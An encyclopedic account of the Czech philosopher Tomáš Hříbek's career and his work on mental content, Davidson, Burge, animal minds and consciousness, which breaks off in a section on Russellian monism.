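# Tomáš Hříbek: the career and work of a Czech philosopher of mind

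## Education and early work on the content of thought, to 2011

Tomáš Hříbek is a Czech philosopher of mind. He works in Prague at the Czech Academy of Sciences, as a senior researcher in its Institute of Philosophy and head of the Department of Applied Philosophy and Ethics. He writes mostly in Czech and has published monographs on the content of thought (2008), consciousness (2017) and assisted death (2021).

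Hříbek's hometown is Prague, according to the Center for Environmental and Technology Ethics – Prague (CETE-P), an EU-funded centre at the Institute. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a PhDr. (a Czech degree below the Ph.D.) from Charles University in spring 1990, a master's degree from Bowling Green State University in Ohio in summer 1995, and a Ph.D. from the University of Minnesota in fall 2006. He also studied in Canada, according to *PhDr. Tomáš Hříbek, Ph.D*, from the Academy of Fine Arts in Prague. He taught in Minneapolis from 2002 to 2005, mainly introductory courses, ethics and political philosophy, and at the University of Minnesota's Duluth campus in 2006.

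At the Institute he worked in the Department of Analytic Philosophy, where his colleagues included Vladimír Havlík and Tomáš Marvan, with whom he also published. He taught analytic philosophy at Charles University in 2008–9, and still teaches there and at Anglo-American University. His courses at the Academy of Fine Arts cover aesthetics, psychoanalysis and contemporary art, and religion in contemporary art. In the 1990s he had already written on Magritte and on the links between logical positivism and the avant-garde, and translated "The End of Art" by the American philosopher Arthur Danto.

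### Content, surroundings and interpretation

Most of Hříbek's work on the mind before 2011 concerns intentional content, which is what a thought is about or represents. The belief that the river is rising is that belief, and not another, because of its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* defines externalism as the view that to have certain thoughts a person must stand in the right relation to the environment. Internalists hold that such thoughts depend solely on the thinker's intrinsic properties.

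The standard argument for externalism comes from a thought experiment by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H2O but another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. A person on Earth in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, has a double on Twin Earth who is identical down to the last particle, apart from the water in their bodies. Both say "water quenches thirst", but the Earthling's word refers to H2O and the double's to XYZ, so what is in the head does not determine what the words mean. Externalists extend the point to thoughts, arguing that the doubles have different beliefs even though nothing inside them differs.

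Tyler Burge, the philosopher who matters most for Hříbek's early work, gave the argument a social form. A patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because English speakers use "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints. If his body and its history were the same but doctors in his community also applied the word to ailments of the thigh, his belief would have a different content and might be true. Burge calls his position anti-individualism. In *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez describe it as the view that what kind of mental state a creature is in depends, in many cases, on its relations to the physical or social environment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, David Chalmers, Gabriel Segal and other internalists defend versions of "narrow"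 content, which physical doubles would share, though externalism remains the more popular view.

Donald Davidson, another American, reached externalism differently, by asking how anyone understands a stranger. *Donald Davidson*, a Czech collection by Peregrin, Polák and colleagues to which Hříbek contributed two chapters, starts from a scene that Davidson took from his teacher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist in the jungle hears people call out "gavagai" when rabbits are nearby. The linguist knows neither what the speakers mean nor what they believe, and cannot work out either without knowing the other. Gozzano (1999), in *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality*, quotes Davidson on this circle. To escape it, Davidson begins with the sentences that speakers hold true and the circumstances in which they do so. The interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly consistent and right about their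 surroundings (the principle of charity), and records, for example, that "gavagai" is true just when a rabbit is nearby. Enough such findings together yield a theory of both meanings and beliefs. Hence, for Davidson, a creature that is not largely rational has no thoughts, because it has none that anyone could interpret.

Davidson later used the idea of triangulation to explain what makes a thought a thought about a rabbit. The rabbit causes light to strike the eye, the eye sends signals to the brain, and every link in this chain is a cause of the thought. Davidson held that a link becomes the object of thought only when two creatures react to it and to each other's reactions, and in this case the link they both react to is the rabbit. He also concluded from his views on language and interpretation that animals without language do not think, a claim that Hříbek examined at length after 2011.

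### Mental causation

Hříbek's first full article on the mind dealt with an older puzzle, how mind and body can interact. A decision to raise an arm, for example, seems to make the arm go up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the difficulty in four statements, taken from Campbell, that cannot all be true: the body is a material thing, the mind is a spiritual thing, the two interact, and spirit and matter do not interact.

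In "Descartes, Davidson a kauzální impotence mysli" (1996; in English, "Descartes, Davidson, and the Causal Impotence of the Mind") Hříbek takes the mind-body problem to be this problem of mental causation and looks for its origin in Descartes. His abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, names three interpretations of Descartes's notion of causal efficacy: strong dualism, moderate dualism and eliminativism. He begins with strong dualism and its consequences for causal efficacy. Campbell's statements give a rough idea of why the choice among these interpretations matters. A strong dualist holds that mind and body have nothing in common, and then has to explain how one moves the other, which is what Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes in 1643. A moderate dualist can reduce the difference between mind and body enough to make interaction conceivable. An eliminativist avoids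 the conflict by giving something up altogether, possibly the causal efficacy that needed explaining.

Davidson belongs in this company because he tried to keep mental causes without a separate mental substance. His theory, anomalous monism, combines three claims. Mental events cause physical events. Events related as cause and effect fall under strict laws. But no strict laws connect the mental with the physical, because we ascribe beliefs by standards of rationality that have no place in physics. Each mental event must therefore also be a physical event, since it can fall under a strict law only under a physical description. Critics reply that an event's physical properties would then explain all its effects, so that a decision raises the arm because it is a brain event of a certain kind, and its being a decision makes no difference. "Causal impotence", the phrase in Hříbek's title, is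 the usual name for that worry. In his 2008 book he again discussed epiphenomenalism, the view that the mental has no effects, directly after anomalous monism.

Hříbek criticised the British philosopher Andy Clark on the question of whether mental states are real inner states, which determines whether they are causes at all. Clark's *Being There* (1997) drew on robotics and cognitive science to argue that intelligent behaviour often comes from the interaction of body and environment, with little central planning. In "Od Heideggera ke kognitivní vědě" ("From Heidegger to Cognitive Science", 2000), an early comment on robotics, Hříbek found the book informative about advances in that field but philosophically rather imprecise. He complained that Clark seemed unable to decide between realism and instrumentalism about intentional states. Realists think that beliefs exist inside a system whether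 or not anyone ascribes them, while instrumentalists treat talk of beliefs as a tool for predicting what the system will do. If a robot finds its way around a room without an internal map, an instrumentalist can credit it with a belief about where the door is as soon as this helps to predict its path, but a realist has to look for a state inside the robot that plays the role of that belief.

### *The Metaphysics of Anti-Individualism*

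Burge thought that anti-individualism refutes materialism, at least in its usual forms. In outline, he argued that any brain event proposed as identical with the patient's thought about arthritis could also have occurred in the other community. The patient would then have had a thought with a different content, and so a different thought. The brain event could therefore have existed without the thought about arthritis. Since nothing can exist without itself, the thought and the brain event are not identical.

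Hříbek (2007), in *Socialismus, esencialismus a externalismus* ("Socialism, Essentialism and Externalism"), defends two assumptions behind Burge's argument. The first, which he calls "linguistic socialism", is that the rules for expressing a belief in a shared language determine the belief's content. Davidson and Akeel Bilgrami reject it because they hold that what a person thinks does not depend on conventionally fixed meanings. The second, which he calls "semantic essentialism", is that a belief lasts only as long as it keeps its content. Opponents such as John Gibbons hold that a belief has its content by accident, so the same belief might have had another. The argument needs both assumptions. Without linguistic socialism, the move from one community to the other in Burge's thought experiment need not change the patient's thought, and without semantic essentialism, a change of content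 does not produce a different thought.

Hříbek's 332-page book *Metafyzika antiindividualismu* ("The Metaphysics of Anti-Individualism", 2008) develops the argument in full. He had presented parts of it in Minnesota, in a talk on Burge and "constitution materialism" in Mankato in October 2004 and a defence of essentialism about content in St. Paul a year later. According to his abstract for the book, Burge's rejection of materialism is famous, but nobody had properly examined what follows from it. For most of the book, Hříbek looks for a way to keep both anti-individualism and materialism, trying the candidates in the order shown by the chapter headings in his English contents list.

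He starts with the identity of mental and physical events, which is the target of Burge's argument, and with functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. If the role lies wholly inside the head, the doubles on Earth and Twin Earth share it, so functionalism cannot account for the difference between their thoughts. A "wide" functionalism counts the surroundings as part of the role, but Hříbek rejects this too. He then turns to supervenience, the principle that there is no mental difference without a physical one. This principle conflicts directly with Twin Earth when applied to single persons, but not when applied to whole worlds, since a world with XYZ in its rivers differs physically from ours. Hříbek objects that the global version is trivial. The worry is understandable, because a principle that compares only entire worlds does little to explain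 how a particular thought depends on a particular brain.

Hříbek thinks the gap in Burge's arguments is that they do not rule out constitution, the view that a brain event may constitute a thought without being identical with it. A lump of bronze constitutes a statue in this way, since the lump can survive a hammering that destroys the statue. Burge's reasoning shows at most that the thought and the brain event are not identical, which a defender of constitution already accepts. But Hříbek finds constitution unsatisfactory too.

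Hříbek sees three alternatives to the kind of materialism Burge attacked. The first is eliminativism, which would drop talk of beliefs and desires. Hříbek answers that we cannot do without it. The second, "explanatory pluralism" (his own label), holds that psychology and physics each explain things in their own terms and that no metaphysical question remains. He argues that the question does remain. He also rejects the third, a dualism adapted to anti-individualism.

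Having rejected every candidate, Hříbek suggests that the fault may lie in the way we talk about thoughts. He draws on Saul Kripke's "A Puzzle about Belief". Pierre grows up in France, hears about a city called Londres and sincerely says, in French, that it is pretty. Later he moves to a shabby part of London, learns English from his neighbours and sincerely says that London is not pretty, never realising that it is the same city. By our ordinary rules for reporting beliefs, he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, although he has made no logical mistake. The rules alone seem to produce the contradiction. If anti-individualism is true, Hříbek suggests, our intentional discourse may be incoherent, and there might be no satisfactory metaphysics of the mind.

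Hříbek seems to hold this view tentatively. In his summary in the Academy's record of the book, he calls the closing part a speculation, and in *Anti-Individualism, Materialism, Naturalism* (2007) he offers only a conditional argument that the conflict with materialism may be genuine and beyond repair. This caution is warranted, because an argument by elimination is only as strong as its weakest rejection of an alternative, and a materialist would probably contest the rejection of constitution most. The claim that we cannot do without talk of beliefs is also in some tension with the claim that such talk may be incoherent. Both can be true, but then the book leaves us with an indispensable way of speaking that ultimately makes no sense, and an eliminativist might well take that as a reason to try to do without it.

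### Davidson's two externalisms and the divided mind

Davidson's externalism differs from Burge's, and Hříbek wrote a separate study of it for the 2009 collection on Davidson. In *Davidsonovy externalismy* ("Davidson's Externalisms") he argues that Davidson has two theories, and that they do not match the usual division into physical and social externalism. According to the first, which is historical, a person's causal history determines what that person thinks. Davidson's best-known illustration is Swampman, a perfect copy of Davidson that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. It behaves just as he does but has no thoughts, because it has never encountered any of the things its words seem to be about. According to the second, the theory of triangulation, which Hříbek calls interactionist, mental states depend on dealings with other people.

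Hříbek concludes that the two are not quite consistent with each other, and that Davidson's arguments for them are inconclusive. For example, Swampman could talk to its neighbours about the rabbit in front of them within a minute of coming into being. It would then have the interaction but almost none of the history.

His other chapter, "Jak je možná iracionalita?" ("How Is Irrationality Possible?"), concerns a problem for the theory of interpretation. The theory holds that only a largely rational creature has thoughts, yet people deceive themselves and act against their own better judgement. The editors of Peregrin and colleagues' volume present the chapter as addressing how Davidson's postulate of rationality fits with these cases. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004), Davidson answers that nobody can simply believe a contradiction, but a person can believe each of two contradictory things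 as long as something keeps them apart. A father may believe, on the evidence, that his son steals, and also believe that his son is honest, without ever bringing the two beliefs together. To allow for this, Davidson divides the mind into several semi-independent structures of beliefs, desires and memories. Each is orderly enough for an interpreter to make sense of, and the irrationality lies in the relations between them.

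### Evolution

Around the double Darwin anniversary of 2009, Hříbek turned to evolution. He published an essay on Darwin as a philosopher for the 21st century and, a year later, a defence of Richard Dawkins's claim that the existence of God is a scientific hypothesis. In 2011 he co-edited two volumes. For *Z evolučního hlediska* ("From an Evolutionary Point of View"), edited with Havlík, he wrote a chapter of about fifty pages on Darwinism and the forms of creationism and another on the evolution of morality. *Knowledge, Value, Evolution*, edited with Juraj Hvorecký, grew out of a 2009 conference in Prague and ranges from Darwinian theories of knowledge and ethics to empirical work on religion. He wrote the preface with Hvorecký and contributed a paper in which he returned to externalism.

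In *Anti-Individualism, Adaptationism, Materialism*, Hříbek (2011) compares Burge with Daniel Dennett and Ruth Millikan. (PhilPeople lists the paper as "Adaptationism, Deflationism, and Anti-Individualism".) Dennett and Millikan think anti-individualism follows from adaptationism, which explains the traits of organisms by what natural selection favoured them for. Very roughly, Millikan holds that an inner state represents whatever it must match for the mechanisms that use it to do the job selection preserved them for. Since that job depends on the past and on the environment, so does the state's content. Dennett's example is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. If the machine is moved to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight works equally well, the state that used to register quarters comes to register the local coin, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

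On this account externalism does not threaten materialism, because it follows from ordinary biology. In the 2008 book the two were in conflict. Burge rejects the biological route. According to Vicente's *Burge on representation and biological function*, he calls the project "deflationism" and holds that the function of representing accurately does not reduce to any biological function. Accuracy and usefulness can diverge. A rabbit that runs at every rustle, for example, is usually wrong about the fox but lives longer because of it. Vicente examines three of Burge's arguments against deflationism and finds none convincing. A follower of Millikan can reply that the rabbit's alarm gets its content from the few occasions when there was a fox, since only then did running away help the rabbit's ancestors.

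## Animal thought and animal consciousness, 2012 to 2016

"Thoughtful Brutes" (2012), which Hříbek wrote in English, is about Davidson's dispute with the American philosopher John Searle over Davidson's claim that animals without language do not think. It appeared in *Philosophy of John Searle*, Hvorecký and Koťátko's special issue of the journal *Organon F*, with fourteen other papers and Searle's replies to all of them.

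Hříbek likens Davidson to Descartes, who denied that animals think because they do not speak, and Searle to Hume, who thought it obvious that they think. The parallel is loose. Descartes took speech to be a sure sign of thought, whereas Davidson held that there is no thought without speech. Hume looked for similarities between people and animals in their behaviour, and Searle looks for them in the nervous system. Davidson and Searle also both think that the world is ultimately physical, so they do not disagree about souls.

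### Does thought need language?

Searle found two arguments in Davidson. One starts from how finely we distinguish thoughts. We say that a dog knows its master is home. But if the master is Mr Smith, who is also the president of the bank, does the dog know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is? Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle such questions. Searle replied that the dog may still have mental states even if no translation of them into our words is the correct one. He thought Davidson was relying on verificationism, roughly the view that a claim makes sense only if someone could check it.

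Hříbek agrees that the argument is inconclusive, but he thinks Searle is not quite fair to Davidson, who explicitly rejected verificationism in "Rational Animals" (1982). Davidson also conceded there that the argument shows only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". The argument still allows for *de re* belief. A *de dicto* report gives the believer's own way of thinking of a thing, as in "the dog believes that the president of the bank is home". A *de re* report only picks out the thing and says what the believer takes to be true of it, as in "the dog believes, of this man, that he is home".

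Davidson's other argument would rule out even that:

1. To have one belief, a creature must have many.
2. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have a language.
4. Animals have no language, so they have no beliefs.

Searle accepts that beliefs come in networks, but sees no reason why a creature with beliefs should need the concept of belief. A dog sees and smells a cat run up a tree, so it believes that the cat is there and barks up the tree. It can tell without words whether it has got what it wanted.

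Davidson had tried to support the disputed premise by appealing to surprise. Someone who expects a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised. To be surprised, he must realise that his earlier belief was false, which requires a belief about a belief. Hříbek suspects that Searle would dismiss this as speculative psychology, and offers a better argument on Davidson's behalf. A creature with plans has to notice whether they are going well or badly, and this too seems to require the concept of belief. Hříbek leaves the question of whether any animal meets this condition to experiment, and mentions evidence of deception and self-recognition in several species.

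Davidson used triangulation to connect the concept of belief with language. A person bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but not its distance, because that takes a bearing from a second position. Davidson thought that the idea of an objective world also requires a second position, which another creature must provide. By communicating about an object, the two acquire the idea that things may be different from what one of them believes. In later papers he went further and argued that a thought can have a definite object only through triangulation. Hříbek calls this a "fantastically strong claim", since it rules out any thought outside actual communication with another speaker.

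Davidson's theory would also rule out solitary human thought. Hříbek asks why someone could not triangulate alone, by walking around an object and checking it from several sides. This objection works well against Davidson's later claim, because a single creature that moves about can pick out a stable object. It is less effective against his earlier claim, since Davidson could reply that the walker only replaces one expectation with another and never forms the idea of having been wrong. Hříbek also objects that researchers in animal behaviour and child development now routinely ascribe beliefs to creatures without language, which makes a theory that forbids this seem outdated. He prefers Searle's evolutionary approach, which holds that perception is much older than language and so cannot need an interpreter to fix its content. On this approach, what an animal perceives depends on what it can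 discriminate and how it uses this ability to find its way around.

### Between Davidson and Searle

Hříbek does not simply side with Searle. He first concludes that Searle is closer to Davidson than he seems. Searle grants that without language an animal cannot think that "eat" is a transitive verb, that a piece of paper is legal tender, or what would have happened if things had gone differently. In a later book Searle adds that animals act only on desires, so no animal can be loyal or brave if loyalty and courage require other reasons. Searle also holds that sentences get their meaning from intentions that do not depend on language, but complicated sentences would need equally complicated intentions, and he does not explain where that complexity comes from.

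Davidson wrote in a late essay that we lack a vocabulary for the stages between no thought and thought. Hříbek takes this to mean that infants, early humans and animals may have thought in some sense, though we are not justified in saying what.

Diana Couto (2022), in *Can There Be Thought Without Words?*, reads all of Davidson's arguments this way. On her account he never denied that animals think, and claimed only that nobody could ever confirm it. Saying that a dog believes its owner is home may help us predict what the dog will do, but saying that a heat-seeking missile wants to hit its target may also help us predict the missile's path. Young vervet monkeys give the wrong alarm calls less often as they grow up, apparently because adults correct them, but Couto argues that we cannot tell from their behaviour whether they recognise a mistake or merely adjust. Her reading fits Davidson's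 more cautious remarks, and she quotes him calling one of his arguments only "a proposal". It is harder to reconcile with the four-step argument above, which concludes that animals have no beliefs. If she is right, though, the success of research on animal behaviour does not refute Davidson in the way Hříbek supposes, because a sceptic can accept all the data.

Hříbek's second conclusion is that Davidson and Searle both wrongly assume that all thought is propositional. He suggests that animals may think without having thoughts that a that-clause could state. Their thinking may be more like imagining something, or like reaching a goal by a process that no explicit propositions describe.

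He says that he cannot develop the theory in the paper. A belief can be wrong because the proposition believed can be false, so the theory would need another account of how an animal's thought can be wrong. It would also have to explain how one such thought leads to another, since the usual rules of inference apply to propositions. It would need to specify what observations would distinguish this kind of thinking from propositional thinking. If human thought grew out of it, Davidson's question about the stages in between would again need an answer.

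### The chapter on animal minds

Hříbek discussed some candidates for such a theory four years later in "Pojem animální mysli" ("The Concept of Animal Mind"), his chapter in Müllerová, Černý and Doležal's *Kapitoly o právech zvířat* ("Chapters on Animal Rights", 2016). He leaves aside our duties to animals and criticizes moral philosophers such as Peter Singer, who base those duties on the capacity to suffer, for relying on intuition and everyday observation to decide which animals have minds. He argues that ethics and law need a sounder basis, which requires knowing where in evolution mental life begins and what it is like, and that philosophers can help only by working with the sciences.

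Two of the candidates concern the form of animal thoughts. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who studied baboons in southern Africa, concluded from the animals' grasp of rank and kinship that baboons have a language-like code in the brain. Elisabeth Camp replies that a branching diagram, like a family tree, would represent rank just as well and would also explain why baboons reason this way only about social life. Jacob Beck compares animal thoughts to pictures. "A woman with a gentle smile" describes the *Mona Lisa* better than "a fireman riding a donkey", but no set of sentences translates the painting exactly.

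José Luis Bermúdez shows how experiments can narrow down what an animal has in mind. Rats in a cross-shaped maze find the food even when they start from a different arm each time, so they have not just memorised a series of movements. They also find it after the experimenters rotate the maze in the room. Bermúdez concludes that they represent the food's location within the maze.

Hříbek himself objects to the assumption, behind most of these proposals, that we could discover what an animal thinks by deciphering a code in its head, whether the code resembles a language or a map, without paying attention to its behaviour. He finds it hard to accept that the mind is so independent of behaviour. This objection creates a difficulty for his 2012 suggestion, since maps and pictures are the obvious models for non-propositional thought.

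Daniel Dennett avoids the inner code. He holds that if we can reliably predict a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, then it has beliefs. A computer or even a thermostat may qualify. Dennett tried the method on vervet monkeys in Kenya, with what Hříbek calls very modest results. Stephen Stich goes further and would drop the notion of content from the study of behaviour, eventually including human behaviour. Hříbek does not choose between these views. He finds that most authors credit animals with at least some thought and consciousness, and he values the dissenters because they may expose prejudices based on little more than a long tradition.

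### Representationalism and its critics

The last part of the chapter is largely the same as a separate article, "Mají zvířata vědomí?" ("Do Animals Have Consciousness?", 2016). Hříbek says there that he wants to present the main positions clearly rather than defend one. He adds that his preference will probably show, and the article does favour Dennett.

Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for the one who has it. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could be a zombie, a perfect physical and functional copy of a person without phenomenal consciousness. Hříbek asks whether animals might be zombies in this sense. He thinks hardly anyone today believes that they are. Following the historian John Cottingham, he thinks Descartes did not believe it either, because Descartes denied that animals think but not that they feel.

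The usual way to exclude animal zombies is representationalism, which explains what an experience is like by what it represents. Michael Tye asks us to look at a blue square and then to attend to the experience itself. We find only the blue and the square shape, which belong to the thing we are looking at. Hříbek sets out the argument as follows:

1. The phenomenal character of an experience is a property that introspection can reach.
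2. Introspection finds no properties of an experience apart from its intentional content.
3. Therefore the phenomenal character of an experience is identical with its intentional content.

Searle and Ned Block hold that introspection finds more than content. Searle says that a sudden rush of elation is not about anything. Tye replies that even pains represent something, namely damage to the body, and that we feel them in the foot, for example, rather than in the brain. He holds that a representation is conscious only if its content is available for forming beliefs, among other conditions, so a photograph can represent a person without feeling anything. Tye takes flexible learning as evidence that an animal meets these conditions. He therefore counts fish and bees as conscious, but not plants or single-celled organisms.

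Blindsight is a problem for this test. People with the condition find their way around obstacles and correctly judge what is in front of them, yet report that they see nothing. If people can respond this flexibly without visual experience, bees might too, so a bee that learns might still be a zombie.

Peter Carruthers draws a more general lesson from such cases. He also uses David Armstrong's example of a driver who "wakes up" after a long stretch of road and realises that he has been steering without being aware of it. The driver must have perceived the bends and the other cars, or he would have crashed. What he lacked, according to Carruthers, was a thought about his own perceptions, a "higher-order" thought. Hříbek sums up what this means for animals:

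1. Animals have no higher-order thoughts.
2. Without higher-order thoughts there is no consciousness.
3. Therefore animals have no consciousness.

Carruthers still thinks we have reason enough to treat animals decently, because they may suffer without being aware of it, just as a performer absorbed in a role can be injured without noticing.

Tye rejects the claim that consciousness needs higher-order thoughts. He thinks the driver's perceptions were conscious even though the driver paid no attention to them. Fred Dretske adds that Carruthers would have to deny consciousness to toddlers as well, and asks whether a dog that scratches itself is really unaware of the itch just because it has no concept of an itch. Carruthers finds it incoherent to say that an experience has a subjective quality its subject is unaware of. The example of the driver cannot settle the dispute, because each side describes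 it in its own terms.

Rocco Gennaro agrees with Carruthers about what consciousness requires, but thinks that some animals are conscious. He argues that a simple thought about oneself is enough, and that animals that remember particular past events may have such thoughts.

Michael Tomasello's team placed a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee at opposite doors of a room with two baskets of food, one of which only the subordinate could see. When the doors opened, the subordinate went for the basket hidden from the dominant chimpanzee. The team concluded that chimpanzees understand what others can see. Daniel Povinelli objected that the subordinate need only have learned which postures and head turns usually come before a dominant animal moves towards food.

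Hříbek reports a further step in favour of Carruthers. If chimpanzees cannot see others as subjects, they cannot see themselves as subjects either, because seeing others as subjects presupposes seeing oneself as one. As he states it, this does not follow, since a chimpanzee might see itself as a subject without being able to see others that way. Povinelli's objection therefore weakens one piece of evidence for higher-order thought in chimpanzees but does not show that they lack such thought.

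### Dennett's alternative

Tye and Carruthers both assume that there are facts about how things seem to a subject beyond what the subject does and reports. Dennett denies this and rejects the idea of qualia, properties of experience that are supposed to be indescribable, intrinsic, private and immediately obvious to the person who has them.

Two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, have both stopped enjoying the brand they work for. Chase says that the coffee tastes the same to him, but his standards have risen and he no longer likes it. Sanborn says that his standards are the same, but his taste buds or some other part of his taste system must have changed. On the usual view, one man has kept his old quale and reacts to it differently, and the other has a new one. Dennett replies that the taste is not a separate event, somewhere between the tongue and the verdict, to which the reactions are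 then added. Chase's wife has the right idea when she tells him that adding dislike to an experience changes the experience.

Dennett thinks the belief in such an event comes from imagining a place in the brain where everything arrives and an inner spectator watches. He calls this place the Cartesian theatre, which Hříbek translates as a cinema. He challenges the idea with a visual illusion in which a red light flashes on the left and then a green one flashes on the right. With the right timing, people report a single spot that moves across and changes from red to green on the way. The puzzle is how they can see it turn green before the green light has come on.

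Someone who believes in the theatre has two explanations. In the first, which Dennett calls Stalinist after the Soviet show trials, the brain holds back the experience until both signals are in and then shows a doctored version. In the second, which he calls Orwellian, the person briefly experiences two separate lights, but the memory is rewritten before anyone can ask. Both explanations fit everything the person says or does and everything we could find in the brain, so Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which is right. His conclusion is open to the objection Searle raised against Davidson, that something may be the case even if nobody could find it out.

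In Dennett's own theory, the multiple drafts model, different parts of the brain register different features, which don't have to be sent to a centre to be viewed again. The brain holds several versions of events at once and constantly revises them, like drafts of a scientific paper, and none is the official version. What a person experienced becomes definite only in response to a question, from outside or inside.

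Hříbek thinks many philosophers are too quick to say that Dennett has explained consciousness away. He thinks Dennett wants to rethink consciousness rather than eliminate it, and offers a very serious alternative, though not a completely successful solution. The journal's two anonymous referees both protested that Dennett ignores intuitions any theory should respect. Hříbek answered in a long footnote that a scientific theory may overturn some of our intuitions, and that Dennett's opponents give up on scientific explanation too early. He leaves open whether Dennett has changed the subject from consciousness to verbal reports, which is probably the most serious question about the theory.

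### Four consequences for animals

Hříbek draws four consequences from Dennett's theory. The first is that we need not worry about animal zombies. If an animal behaves flexibly enough, and has the complex structure this requires, we should call it conscious and not ask whether it has no inner experience. In a single sentence about robots, Hříbek adds that if consciousness is a matter of being able to report, in words or in some other way, Dennett is willing to grant it to beings made of silicon as well as to organisms. Hříbek does not say whether he agrees.

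The theory also removes an obstacle to research. Thomas Nagel argued that science can never show us what it is like to be a bat. But he thought bat experience was so foreign to us because of a scientific finding, that bats navigate by echoes. Hříbek asks why, if science can reveal that much, it could not reveal more. Kathleen Akins looked to later research and concluded that Nagel was not entitled to assume that a bat has a subjective point of view at all. Dennett holds that such a unified point of view is a product of human language and culture.

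It follows that we should stop looking for a place in the bat's brain where the animal itself is. We are tempted to look for one when we read about the parts of its nervous system, and Dennett traces this habit to the Cartesian theatre. Many stories could be told about what goes on inside a person, and one of them is special only because the person would tell it if asked. A bat tells no stories, so there is no reason to expect a single correct account of what it is like to be a bat.

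Finally, Hříbek expects that Dennett and Tye would largely agree on which animals are conscious. But Tye has to find a line between creatures that feel something and creatures that do not, whereas Dennett can study how different species organise information and what this enables them to do. On Dennett's approach, species will have different kinds of consciousness because they differ greatly in both respects, and new findings may change our view of any of them.

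## The 2017 book on consciousness and its critics

In 2017 Hříbek published *Jaké to je, nebo o čem to je?* (in English, "What It's Like, or What It's About?"), a monograph on how consciousness fits into a material world. His article on animal consciousness a year earlier had favoured Dennett without openly taking his side, but in the book he openly sides with Dennett, up to a point. Later in 2017 the journal *Filosofie dnes* ("Philosophy Today") printed Hříbek's summary of the book, comments by four colleagues and his replies.

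Hříbek (2017) writes in *Précis knihy Jaké to je, nebo o čem to je?* that he meant the book partly as an introduction, because no Czech text covered the previous quarter-century of debate in detail. He prefers materialism, and the first five of the seven chapters present materialist answers to dualism. In the sixth and longest chapter, he argues that materialists and dualists share a doubtful assumption.

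### What dualists and materialists share

Contemporary dualists rely mainly on two arguments. Chalmers argues that if we can conceive of zombies, they are possible, and that if they are possible, materialism is false. Frank Jackson imagines Mary, a scientist who knows everything about the neurophysiology of colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white laboratory. When she gets out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does, a complete physical theory would leave something out.

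For materialism, Hříbek uses a causal argument that he takes from Jaegwon Kim:

1. Some phenomenal events have physical effects.
2. All physical effects have purely physical causes.
3. The physical effects of phenomenal events have no additional causes.
4. Therefore phenomenal events are physical events.

If a pain makes someone pull a hand away, and the movement has only a physical cause, then the pain must be that cause. Following David Papineau, Hříbek treats the premise that physical effects have purely physical causes as an empirical claim, which scientific progress since the 17th century has made more probable.

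Most materialists admit that zombies are conceivable and that Mary learns something. They say we have special concepts for our own experiences, which work rather like the word "this", and that Mary only acquires a new way of thinking about a physical state. Dennett admits neither claim. He thinks that if Mary knew the complete physical theory, she could work out what red looks like before leaving the laboratory.

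Chalmers and materialists such as Tye disagree about whether phenomenal properties are physical, but both assume that these properties exist and that a theory of consciousness has to explain them. Hříbek doubts this. He had long found Nagel's phrase "what it is like" too vague to build a theory on.

### The argument against phenomenal character

Many materialists welcomed Dennett's attack on qualia but held that something more modest survives it, such as the way fresh coffee smells to someone. Hříbek calls the traditional properties "inflationary" qualia and the modest ones "deflationary" qualia, and asks what content the modest notion still has.

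Hříbek considers two ways to define deflationary qualia. The first uses the thought experiments and defines them as whatever a zombie lacks or Mary does not know about. Hříbek argues that if nobody still claims these properties are intrinsic, indescribable, private and immune to error, they may be ordinary physical properties that merely dispose us to describe them as qualitative. The second is to attend to an experience and point inwardly to its character. If the experience is of a tomato, Tye thinks we point to a property of the tomato, while David Rosenthal, who defends a higher-order theory like Carruthers's, thinks we point to a property of the experience. Because the theorists cannot agree on what they are pointing at, Hříbek concludes that there are no deflationary qualia either.

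He admits that the argument is not deductively valid, because someone may still give the notion a clear content, though he thinks this less and less likely after so many failures. Another weakness is that reductive materialists already believe that phenomenal properties are physical. If the property Mary learns about turns out to be physical, they will say that we have discovered what phenomenal character is, rather than that it does not exist. People also once disagreed about what lightning was, but their disagreement did not show that lightning did not exist.

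Hříbek thinks we can give up phenomenal character without giving up consciousness. Chalmers himself grants that science can explain attention, perception and memory by their functions, and Dennett keeps all of these. Besides the multiple drafts model, the book presents Dennett's idea that the stream of consciousness results from our talking to ourselves.

In the last chapter Hříbek disagrees with Dennett, whom he reads as explaining consciousness by representation. Hříbek already suspected at the end of his 2008 book that our talk about representation is incoherent. Chalmers's "hard problem" is to explain why a brain process should be accompanied by a phenomenal property. Hříbek adds a "hardest problem", which is that intentional discourse may be a pseudo-discourse and so a poor basis for explaining consciousness. He therefore accepts more of Dennett's criticism of other theories than of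 Dennett's own theory.

### Mihálik on Russellian monism

Jakub Mihálik, a colleague at the Institute, defends Russellian monism, which the book rejects. The view draws on Bertrand Russell's observation that physics describes what things do, such as how an electron attracts protons and repels other electrons, but not what they are in themselves. As Mihálik explains in *Russelliánský monismus jako svébytné metafyzické stanovisko* ("Russellian Monism as a Self-Standing Metaphysical Position"), Russellian monists hold that physics describes only structure and relations, that further properties must underlie these, and that at least some of those properties are either phenomenal or "protophenomenal". A protophenomenal property is not itself an experience, but many of them, suitably arranged, make one up. Panpsychists choose the phenomenal version, on which something like experience exists even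 in the smallest parts of matter.

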